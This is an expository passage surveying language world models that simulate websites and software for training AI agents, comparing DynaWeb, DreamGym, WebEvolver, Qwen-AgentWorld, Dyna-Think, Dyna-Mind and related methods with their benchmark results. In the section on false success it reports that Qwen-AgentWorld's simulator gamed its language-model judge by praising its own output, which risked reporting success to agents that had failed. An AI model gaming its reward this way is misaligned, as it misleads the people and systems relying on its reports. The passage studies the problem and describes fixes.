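A language world model is a language model that predicts, in text, what an environment returns after an agent's action, such as a click, typed text or a call to a software tool. The customer model, by contrast, could only choose from a fixed list of replies. A language world model usually represents a web page as its accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's links, buttons and fields.

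*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these models and distinguishes two kinds of prediction. Some models predict the whole next state, which works well if states are short. In structured environments such as ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, they predict single steps correctly about 99% of the time. Many web models predict only what changes, because a web page can run to thousands of tokens and a click may change only a few. The survey also notes that a text state rarely has a single correct successor, which makes errors harder to measure than in a maze.

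Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, introduced DreamGym, in which one language model writes both the next state and the reward. Suppose the task is to buy a blue rain jacket in size M for less than $60, and the agent is looking at a list of search results. One simulated step might go like this:

1. The agent clicks on the second result, a rain jacket for $52.
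2. The world model receives the task, the earlier pages and actions, the click, and a few similar transitions from a replay buffer.
3. The model reasons in text that the click should open a product page with the same price and a choice of colors and sizes.
4. It writes the page as a short list: the jacket's name, $52, black or blue, sizes S, M and L, and a Buy button. It leaves out the headers and formatting code of a real page.
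5. It gives a reward of 0, because the agent has not bought anything yet. Only a final step that completes the task earns 1.

Suppose the real shop has sold out of blue jackets in size M. The model's input does not include this fact, and the task mentions exactly that combination, so the model may well generate a page that lists the jacket as available. The agent then buys it and receives a reward of 1 for clicks that would fail in the real shop. A reader could not spot the error from the text alone, because every line of the simulated page is believable.

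Dreamer 4 reduced this risk by hiding the task from the part of its network that predicts the future. DreamGym gives its world model the task because this helps the model interpret the agent's actions and judge success.

### Learning from whole attempts

Many of these agents learn with GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts succeeds, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempt more probable.

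If the simulator wrongly rewards a second attempt, the false success and the real one both have an advantage of 1, so the policy learns them equally strongly.

GRPO has no critic, so the agent never bootstraps from the value of a simulated state. This avoids the hallucinated values that Jafferjee and colleagues described, but it makes training depend more on the final reward, because an error in that reward affects every action in the attempt.

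The simulator in these systems is separate from the agent, unlike in Dyna-Think and Dyna-Mind, which train an agent to simulate outcomes within its own reasoning.

### How DynaWeb trains its simulator and its agent

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a web agent without letting it visit any websites. The agent started as NNetNav, an 8-billion-parameter language model already trained on recorded browsing. The world model started as gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI.

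Each recorded step contains a page, an action and the page that followed. Ding and colleagues showed all three to gpt-oss-120b and had it describe what changed and why. They then fine-tuned the same model to produce that reasoning and description from the first page and the action alone. During simulation, this world model predicts the change and then edits the current page to match. It needs no extra training to edit the page, since it can already follow such instructions. Ding and colleagues trained a separate world model for each of their two benchmarks.

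Training the agent then takes five steps:

1. Pick a page from a recorded trajectory, either at its start or partway through, much as MBPO starts its branched rollouts from stored states.
2. Let the agent and the world model take turns for up to five steps.
3. Have a language model judge whether the agent completed the task, for a reward of 1 or 0.
4. Replace a random half of the simulated attempts with expert trajectories from NNetNav's own training data.
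5. Update the policy with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that compares how probable each whole attempt is under the new and old policies, and limits the effect of large differences.

### What DynaWeb gained from a trained simulator

WebArena has 812 tasks on five self-hosted websites, while WebVoyager uses live websites. The table gives success rates averaged over sites. WebRL, an earlier method, collects attempts in online web environments, scores them with a trained reward model, and learns from the results.

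| | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| NNetNav, the starting agent | 15.8% | 28.5% |
| WebRL | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| DynaWeb, prompted gpt-oss-120b as simulator | 20.9% | 28.6% |
| DynaWeb, trained world model | 31.0% | 35.4% |

The third row comes from an ablation in which Ding and colleagues prompted gpt-oss-120b to act as the simulator instead of fine-tuning it. Everything else stayed the same, including the expert trajectories. The agent kept only a third of its gain on WebArena and almost none on WebVoyager. The simulator therefore had to learn how pages respond to actions, because general knowledge of the web was not enough. The expert trajectories also cannot explain the whole improvement, since the agent had them in both cases.

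Agents trained only on simulated trajectories tended to do worse than the supervised baseline. They did much better when about 40% of the trajectories were real, and raising that share further brought little gain.

Simulated attempts of four or five steps worked best. Shorter ones ended before the agent could complete much, and longer ones accumulated errors. About 64% of the actions in the test data changed only part of the page, and the model described 97% of those changes correctly. The other 36% loaded a new page, and the model's predictions of these pages were completely wrong about 12% of the time. If such errors are independent, about 20% of five-step attempts contain at least one completely wrong page, and 36% of ten-step attempts do. The true shares are probably higher, because errors compound.

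On GitHub, however, success fell from 14.1% for NNetNav to 11.2%. Ding and colleagues attribute the weak results to long tasks with many possible actions and fast-changing pages.

### Other simulators and how well their training transfers

*WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2025) used simulated browsing to help an agent that had stopped improving. The agent, based on Llama-3.3 70B, attempted 1,516 tasks on real websites. An untuned copy of the same model picked out the successful attempts, and the agent learned to imitate them. One round of this training raised success on WebVoyager from 33.0% to 38.7%, but two more rounds did not raise it further.

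Fang and colleagues then used a world model to simulate the tasks the agent had failed on real sites. Adding the simulated attempts that the judge accepted raised success to 42.5%. A control that generated attempts without a world model reached 39.0%. Learning how pages change therefore seems to have helped, though the difference is only about 17 of 473 tasks.

For DreamGym, Chen and colleagues compared agents trained only in simulation with agents trained on 80,000 real transitions. They tested three agents with two learning algorithms, which gave six comparisons per environment. On WebShop, a test version of an online store, the scores were usually close, such as 63.9% against 65.0%. On ALFWorld, the simulation-trained agents did worse in all six comparisons. On a smaller version of WebArena, they did better in all six but completed only 9.1% to 14.5% of the tasks.

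Combining simulated and real experience worked better. Agents that practiced in DreamGym and then trained on 5,000 real transitions beat agents trained on 80,000 real transitions in 15 of 18 comparisons. A simulator that is too inaccurate for the whole of training can still be useful if real experience can correct the policy at the end. The 5,000 transitions don't include the recorded data used to train the simulator, but DreamGym needed fairly little of it. On WebShop, a simulator trained on 10,000 recorded transitions was enough for agents to reach success rates above 50%.

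*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses one model to simulate far more environments: software tools, web search, command-line terminals, programming, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The team trained it on more than 10 million recorded trajectories, then had it simulate 4,000 tasks for OpenClaw, an agent platform that was not in its training data. Training an agent on these simulated tasks raised its score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8. This supports DynaWeb's finding that a model needs specific training to be a useful simulator.

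Even a trained simulator did not always help. On Tool Decathlon, a benchmark with 32 software applications, practice in plain simulation lowered the score from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 when the team gave the simulator instructions for each task, such as when to return an error, which results to withhold and what final state counted as success. The instructions made practice both harder and better grounded, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

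*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) uses a masked diffusion model instead of an ordinary language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it may commit to a delivery fee before writing the address that determines it. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, in any order, so it can write the address first.

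Deshpande trained an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model and a 27-billion-parameter ordinary model as simulators on the same 239,403 trajectories, then trained three small agents in each simulator. The agents were tested in three environments absent from the simulators' training data. Training in the diffusion model gave better results for all nine combinations of agent and environment, by 5.3 points on average. One reason may be that its outputs varied more. When every attempt in a GRPO group earns the same reward, the agent learns nothing from that group. This happened in 34.6% of groups with the diffusion model and 47.3% with the ordinary one.

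The table compares the five systems. The survey by Li and colleagues also lists SWE-World (2026) among models that represent digital systems as structured text.

| | What it simulates | Where the agent's reward comes from | Real data behind the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaWeb | Web pages | A language model judges each attempt | Recorded browsing from NNetNav |
| WebEvolver | Web pages | An untuned language model judges each attempt | The agent's own attempts at 1,516 tasks |
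| DreamGym | A shop, household tasks, websites | The simulator writes it | Thousands of recorded transitions |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Seven kinds of software environment | Task-specific criteria or known answers | Over 10 million trajectories |
| Deshpande's diffusion model | Tools, coding, research, customer service | Fixed checks on the state | 239,403 trajectories |

### Losing track of the state

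A real shop keeps its stock and the customer's cart in a database, but a language world model usually has only the text so far, so it has to work out the state again at every step. Deshpande checked whether simulated states stayed correct as episodes went on. The share of states that passed fell from 96.8% in the first five turns to 91.7% after turn 25 for the diffusion model, and from 96.1% to 89.4% for the ordinary model.

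WebEvolver's simulator deteriorated much faster. GPT-4o scored the overall quality of the simulator's predicted pages at 73% one step into an episode, 52% at two steps and 45% at three. Retraining on new real attempts had raised the one-step score from 51% to 73%, but the three-step score did not improve. More data of the same kind may therefore improve single predictions without making long episodes reliable.

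DynaWeb addresses this by stopping after five steps. DreamGym instead gives its model the full history of the episode, and removing that history made the simulated states noticeably less consistent. The Qwen team found that its simulator needed a detailed description of the starting state, such as the installed software and the contents of files.

If an environment follows precise rules, a language model can also write the simulator as a program, an approach that Li and colleagues review. The program stores the state and applies the same rules every time, including any the language model got wrong.

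### Invented content

Deshpande's ordinary model referred to things that were not in the environment's state in 8.7% of turns, compared with 3.9% for the diffusion model. But the diffusion model corrupted unique identifiers more often, in 2.9% of turns compared with 0.6%, and more often repeated itself when a tool returned results over several pages. Human reviewers also noticed that it tended to keep returning errors once a tool call had failed.

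Fang and colleagues consider invented content a minor risk because the agent is learning which actions to take, and they argue that made-up pages may even add useful variety. Their agent improved, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the invented content. An invented headline probably does little harm to an agent learning to navigate a news site, but an invented button or product option can teach it a route that doesn't exist.

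DreamGym gives its model similar stored transitions and has it reason before it writes. Success on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 59.2% without the stored transitions, and to 55.8% without the reasoning. The simulated pages also contained more factual errors when the reasoning was removed.

Search is harder to simulate because a simulated search engine has to state facts about the world. On the Qwen team's test of simulation quality, no model scored above 38 out of 100 for search, while the best scores for software tools and programming were around 70. An agent that trains on false search results may learn to treat them as true.

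The team solved this by making the whole world fictional. It built 1,000 databases of invented facts, such as a ranking of smartphones that do not exist, and had the simulator return search results based on them. This way, the agent could not answer from memory or confuse the invented facts with real ones. The simulator also left full answers out of the search summaries, so the agent had to open pages to find them.

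Practice in these simulated worlds raised an agent's accuracy on a real search benchmark from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent that practiced with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the first 60 training steps. The agent trained in simulation learned to open more pages, while the agent trained on live search learned to open fewer. The simulation-trained agent's advantage therefore seems to come from harder practice rather than greater realism.

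### False success and unreliable rewards

A simulator may predict success too often if its training data contains few failures, as Guo and colleagues found with their video model. The web simulators may have the same weakness. Ding and colleagues removed recordings with invalid actions before training DynaWeb's world model, and WebEvolver's world model was trained on attempts that had passed a test for success. Both training sets therefore probably contained few examples of what a site does when an action fails. Ding and colleagues measured how well their agent did on real sites, but not how often a simulated success would have failed there.

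*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a related problem with its simulator, which was trained partly by reinforcement learning, with a language model scoring each prediction. The simulator learned to raise its scores by praising its own output, with phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated." It was exploiting errors in its judge, much as an agent can exploit errors in a world model. This behavior could also lead the simulator to report success to an agent that has failed.

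The team made three changes. Part of the reward now came from code that checks whether a prediction is correct. The judge required an exact match wherever only one output could be right, such as the contents of a file. The team also gave the judge only the predicted output, without the reasoning before it.

The agent's reward can be wrong in the same way if a language model decides whether an attempt succeeded. In WebEvolver, the judge and the agent started as the same model, so they may share mistakes. For the fictional search worlds, the Qwen team computed the correct answers from each database in advance, so the reward did not depend on whether an answer sounded convincing. Deshpande used fixed checks on the state, which give the same result every time. But such a check would accept a payment that the simulator had wrongly recorded as completed.

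### Which simulators keep learning

Deep Dyna-Q refined its customer model after every real conversation, as Sutton's design requires. WebEvolver follows the same loop more slowly, training its world model on the agent's first round of real attempts and again after a second round. DynaWeb, Qwen-AgentWorld and Deshpande's models train once, before the agent starts to practice.

*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, includes DreamGym among systems whose world models develop along with the agent, because its replay buffer grows during training. However, the new entries are simulated. If the model generates a blue jacket in size M that the real shop doesn't have, that transition can enter the buffer and serve as an example for later predictions. More simulated visits may then reinforce the error, which a visit to the real shop would correct.

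A fixed simulator is convenient because the agent needs no further access to the real environment, but in the ticket-booking experiments, planning with a frozen customer model eventually did more harm than good. DynaWeb's expert trajectories offer some protection against this by giving the policy correct examples. As in Dreamer 4, however, no new experience corrects the world model while the agent practices.

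## Simulating outcomes inside a language agent's own reasoning

DynaWeb and WebEvolver use two language models, one that acts and one that predicts what websites return. A single model can also do both. Before it acts, it predicts in its reasoning what a candidate action will do, and it can choose a different action if that result looks wrong.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains why a language agent can simulate outcomes without a second network. The record of an agent's work is a text in which actions alternate with observations, so next-token prediction can train the same weights to choose actions and to predict the observations that follow.

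These agents keep one part of Dyna, which is training their predictions on real transitions. But they simulate outcomes at decision time, so they must generate extra text whenever they act. The simulated outcome informs that one decision and need not train the policy. Despite their names, Dyna-Think and Dyna-Mind therefore don't do Dyna-style planning in the sense that applies to DreamerV3 and DynaWeb.

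### How Dyna-Think learns to predict

In *Dyna-Think*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight language model, to operate a desktop computer. The first training data came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4o cut R1's reasoning down to the parts relevant to the chosen action, including any prediction of the action's result, and Qwen learned to imitate the shortened text.

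The agent then succeeded in 22.6% of test tasks, compared with 20.9% for an agent that imitated R1's full reasoning, and its responses were about half as long. Imitating R1's answers without any reasoning gave 17.1%. Yu and colleagues conclude that simulation is the central part of R1's reasoning. However, they did not test a version that lacked only the simulation, and the shortened text also kept other kinds of reasoning.

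In the second stage, the agent attempts real tasks, trains on what happened, and then trains on its successful attempts. The paper compares three prediction targets:

- **Next state.** The agent predicts the whole screen, in text form, after its action.
- **State change.** It predicts only the relevant differences.
- **Critique.** GPT-4o compares the prediction in the agent's reasoning with the real outcome and writes a comment, which the agent learns to add to its own response.

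Suppose the agent plans to copy a file into a folder called dir1 and predicts that this will work, but the folder doesn't exist. The critique might be that it should check for the folder first. The agent learns to make that critique before it knows the outcome.

### One shared network or a separate simulator

*Dyna-Think* also tests "vanilla Dyna", which follows WebEvolver in using a separate language model as the simulator. GPT-4o selects the simulated attempts that seem to succeed. Every method started from the same 116 real attempts, of which 35 were successful. Vanilla Dyna's policy trained on 94 real and simulated attempts, while the other policies trained on only the 35 successful real attempts.

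The main test was 174 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work in applications such as Chrome and VS Code. The agents were also tested on WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows, which this training did not cover. The table gives results over three runs.

| Second-stage training | OSWorld, average | OSWorld, solved at least once | WindowsAgentArena, average |
|---|---|---|---|
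| None | 22.6% | 35.6% | 26.9% |
| Policy only | 23.2% | 38.5% | 28.4% |
| Vanilla Dyna | 24.1% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| Shared network, next state | 25.9% | 43.1% | 34.9% |
| Shared network, state change | 23.2% | 38.5% | not reported |
| Shared network, critique | 26.6% | 44.3% | 32.8% |

On OSWorld, the best shared network leads vanilla Dyna by an average of 2.5 percentage points, or about four tasks. That is not much more than the variation between runs. The "solved at least once" figure for vanilla Dyna is also doubtful, because the paper's breakdown by task type implies about 30%. The evidence from WindowsAgentArena is stronger, because the shared networks lead by 12 to 14 points and vanilla Dyna does worse than the agent it started from.

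The separate simulator in this comparison was trained on only 116 attempts, whereas WebEvolver trained its simulator on attempts at 1,516 tasks. A separate simulator also has to produce screens good enough to train on, while a shared network can benefit from learning to predict even if its predictions are never used as training data. The results favor a shared network when real experience is scarce, but they are little evidence of how a simulator trained on a million trajectories would perform.

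The critique version solved 44.3% of tasks at least once, close to R1's 44.8%. Its responses were shorter, mostly 1.2 to 2.7 times as long as GPT-4o's, compared with 1.7 to 4.9 times for R1. But R1 was more consistent, averaging 31.2%. Prediction training on another 703 attempts raised the number of tasks the agent could solve at least once, but didn't make it much more reliable.

### Reasoning built from real outcomes

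R1's predictions can be wrong, and an agent that imitates them learns the mistakes. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Dyna-Mind*, replaced them with outcomes from the real environment. The first of its two training stages, ReSim, builds each piece of reasoning as follows:

1. From the current state, try many short sequences of actions in the environment itself.
2. Score how promising each one is.
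3. Have a language model summarize the branches, including what really happened in each, and combine them into one piece of reasoning that ends in a choice of action.

A smaller agent then learns to write such reasoning without the search. The method needs an environment that can return to the same state repeatedly, which is easy in a game but often impossible on a live website.

The second stage, Dyna-GRPO, alternates between two kinds of reinforcement learning. One is ordinary GRPO on complete attempts. In the other, the agent writes its reasoning and a plan, runs the plan in the environment, and rewrites its reasoning after seeing the results. If the rewritten reasoning led to a better outcome, training makes the agent more likely to produce it without seeing the results. The agent also trains on the rewriting itself.

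*Dyna-Mind* tested a Qwen2.5-7B agent on ALFWorld and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a badly pushed box can get stuck for good. In the first stage, the agent imitated solutions to about 200 tasks in each game, all chosen from tasks that every method being compared had solved. A language model assigned the simulation score, from 0 to 1, based on how well the predicted states matched the real ones.

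| Training | Sokoban success | Simulation score | ALFWorld success | Simulation score | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating R1 | 72.5% | 0.61 | 59.4% | 0.34 | 24.0× |
| ReSim | 71.9% | 0.62 | 78.9% | 0.37 | 2.0× |
| ReSim, then GRPO | 79.1% | 0.62 | 87.0% | 0.38 | 2.1× |
| ReSim, then Dyna-GRPO | 82.5% | 0.67 | 92.5% | 0.43 | 1.9× |

Token counts are relative to the untrained agent. ReSim matched R1's reasoning on Sokoban and beat it by a wide margin on ALFWorld, with about a twelfth of the text. Dyna-GRPO scored 3 to 6 points higher than GRPO, but it also took more steps in the real environment because it carries out each plan before rewriting it.

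AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a virtual phone, was much harder. A 32-billion-parameter agent averaged 24.2% after ReSim, 27.8% after GRPO and 31.8% after Dyna-GRPO. On task types absent from training, even the Dyna-GRPO agent scored only 22.9%.

### Does better simulation cause success?

In both *Dyna-Think* and *Dyna-Mind*, agents do better on tasks where their predictions are more accurate, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.45 in the first and 0.46 to 0.96 in the second. These correlations could easily arise even if the predictions don't help. A familiar task is easier to predict and to complete, and a failing agent may wander into strange states where prediction is harder.

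Some results fit poorly with the idea that better prediction directly causes better task performance. In *Dyna-Think*, training on successful attempts alone raised prediction accuracy from 38.9% to 46.6%, although that training did not target next-state prediction. The critique version predicted slightly better than R1 (55.7% against 53.1%) but completed fewer tasks. In *Dyna-Mind*, switching from R1's reasoning to ReSim's raised ALFWorld success by almost 20 points, while the simulation score rose only from 0.34 to 0.37. GRPO improved Sokoban performance by 7 points without changing the simulation score. ReSim's reasoning also compares several options and picks a good one, so the agent may have learned to choose better rather than to predict better.

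A causal test has to change what the agent learns about the environment and hold the rest of its training fixed. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*. Their method, PaW, adds a task to ordinary reinforcement learning: the agent's network also learns to predict the observation that followed each selected action. As controls, they either shuffled the observations so that they no longer matched the actions or replaced them with random tokens. The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter agent.

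| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| GRPO with PaW | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| The same, observations shuffled | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| The same, random tokens | 69.8% | 60.8% |

Most of the gain disappeared when the observations no longer matched the actions, so learning what actions do improved the policy. But a PaW agent never writes a prediction when it acts, so the benefit comes entirely through the shared weights. The experiment therefore supports prediction as a training signal, but it does not show whether simulating outcomes in the agent's reasoning helps.

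### Training the policy and the predictions together

PaW uses observations the agent has already collected, so it added only about 2% to training time and did not lengthen the agent's responses. It helped most where rewards were rare. After GRPO alone, Llama 3.2 3B succeeded in only 4.0% of WebShop tasks, because it almost never earned a reward to learn from. With PaW, it succeeded in 62.2%. Predicting observations gives a network something to learn before it receives its first reward, whereas planning did not help at that stage in Sutton's maze. PaW improved the ALFWorld score of a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with a stronger algorithm by one point.

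PaW's performance depends heavily on the loss used to train its predictions. With the usual language-model loss, PaW scored 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, worse than GRPO alone. Web pages contain product codes and other unpredictable text. If the network gives such a token a probability of 0.01, the usual loss has a gradient of magnitude 0.99 with respect to the token's logit, close to the maximum. PaW's loss multiplies this gradient by the probability, which reduces it to about 0.01, and ignores tokens whose probability is already above 0.2.

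In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the agent practices predicting next states before it trains on tasks. It earns a reward of 1 if its prediction is close enough in meaning to the real state, as measured by a separate embedding model, even if the wording differs. This practice raised the final success rate on ALFWorld from 81.0% to 87.9%. Training the same agent to reproduce the next state word for word, with no task training afterward, lowered its success rate from 13.0% before any training to 2.8%.

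Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, reproduced the gain, which was largest on unfamiliar tasks (71.9% to 81.8%). The two papers' results differ on whether an agent can recover from word-for-word training. Later task training brought the agent to 80.4% in the first paper, about level with task training alone, but to only 60.8% in the second. Xu and colleagues also compared how prediction training and task training changed the network's weights. The changes responded to similar input features but had largely separate effects on the output, which suggests that during task training the agent does not simply relearn what it learned from prediction training.

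Training an agent to predict observations can also help later, even if it has no visible effect at first. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned agents on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, with or without the terminal's output as a prediction target. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the two 4-billion-parameter agents initially scored 4.4% and 4.5%. After the same reinforcement learning, the agent trained to predict output scored 7.2%, compared with 5.6% for the other. At 8 billion parameters, the agent trained to predict output did worse with one attempt per task (11.0% against 12.3%) but better with sixteen (27.0% against 23.6%).

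The same paper tested ECHO, which adds prediction of the whole next observation during reinforcement learning. For the 8-billion-parameter agent without earlier prediction training, ECHO lowered the one-attempt score from 12.3% to 9.6%, although it helped on a separate code-editing test. The drop may have occurred because much of an observation is irrelevant to the next decision, which is the problem value-aware model learning addresses. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the agent state what it needs to know before acting, gather transitions that answer that question, and train on a summary of them. They report better results than with next-observation prediction.

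### Choosing how far to look ahead

An agent that simulates before every action uses tokens on decisions that don't need simulation, and long simulations accumulate errors. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose how many steps to simulate each time, including zero. The agent gets its predictions from a separate language model, while a Dyna-Think agent makes its own, but both read the imagined future and then pick a real action.

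Recorded expert play doesn't show how far ahead the expert looked, so Liu and colleagues construct labels for the lookahead length. For each recorded step, they try every length of simulation, measure how probable the expert's action becomes, and subtract a penalty per simulated step. Suppose the log-probability of that action is −1.0 with no lookahead, −0.6 with one step and −0.55 with two, and the penalty is 0.1. The totals are −1.0, −0.7 and −0.75. The highest total is for one step, so that becomes the label. Reinforcement learning in the real environment then adjusts both the lookahead and the policy, again with a penalty for each simulated step.

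With a fixed lookahead, success on ALFWorld peaked at three steps and then fell as the predictions became less accurate. Choosing the lookahead length each time gave higher success with fewer tokens, and it also beat choosing the length at random. An untrained Qwen3-8B agent improved from 19.3% to 41.4% when it could consult the world model, which had learned from expert play and the agent's own attempts. With training, the agent reached 88.6%. Without reinforcement learning it reached only 71.4%, slightly above the 70.7% from plain imitation, so much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. The main comparison doesn't include an agent with the same reinforcement learning and no lookahead, so it is unclear how much the lookahead helps the trained agent.

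### Agents that ignore or misuse predictions

An agent benefits from accurate predictions only if it acts on them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models an exact copy of the environment in which to test actions before taking them. The tasks included Sokoban, navigation and robot manipulation. With the copy available, six models did worse on average, one did the same, and two, both from the GPT-5 family, improved by one or two points. Llama 4 Maverick used the copy in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring a simulation before every action made results even worse.

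The simulations were perfect, so prediction error can't explain the failures. Agents often kept replanning after each simulation without making progress, or misread the results. They also had no training in using the tool, unlike the agents in *Dyna-Mind* and *Imagine-then-Plan*, which may partly explain the failures.

A model can also fail to act on information it can state correctly, even when no outside tool is involved. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a small grid with a key and a locked door. In three examples, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. The researchers asked the question separately from the model's own reasoning, so the examples do not show the model acting against a prediction it had written there. Three examples also do not show how often this failure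 occurs.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose an action. In the median case, its choice stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. A simulation written after that point uses tokens but does not change the action.

The text before that point does matter. When reasoning from a different decision was inserted, the model's forced choice followed it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found the same with Qwen3-8B in a task about moving files that might be locked. Given reasoning written for an unlocked file, the agent tried to move the locked one in 39 test pairs, although its history showed the lock. An agent that relies this heavily on its written reasoning will also act on a wrong prediction, even when the same context contains evidence against that prediction.
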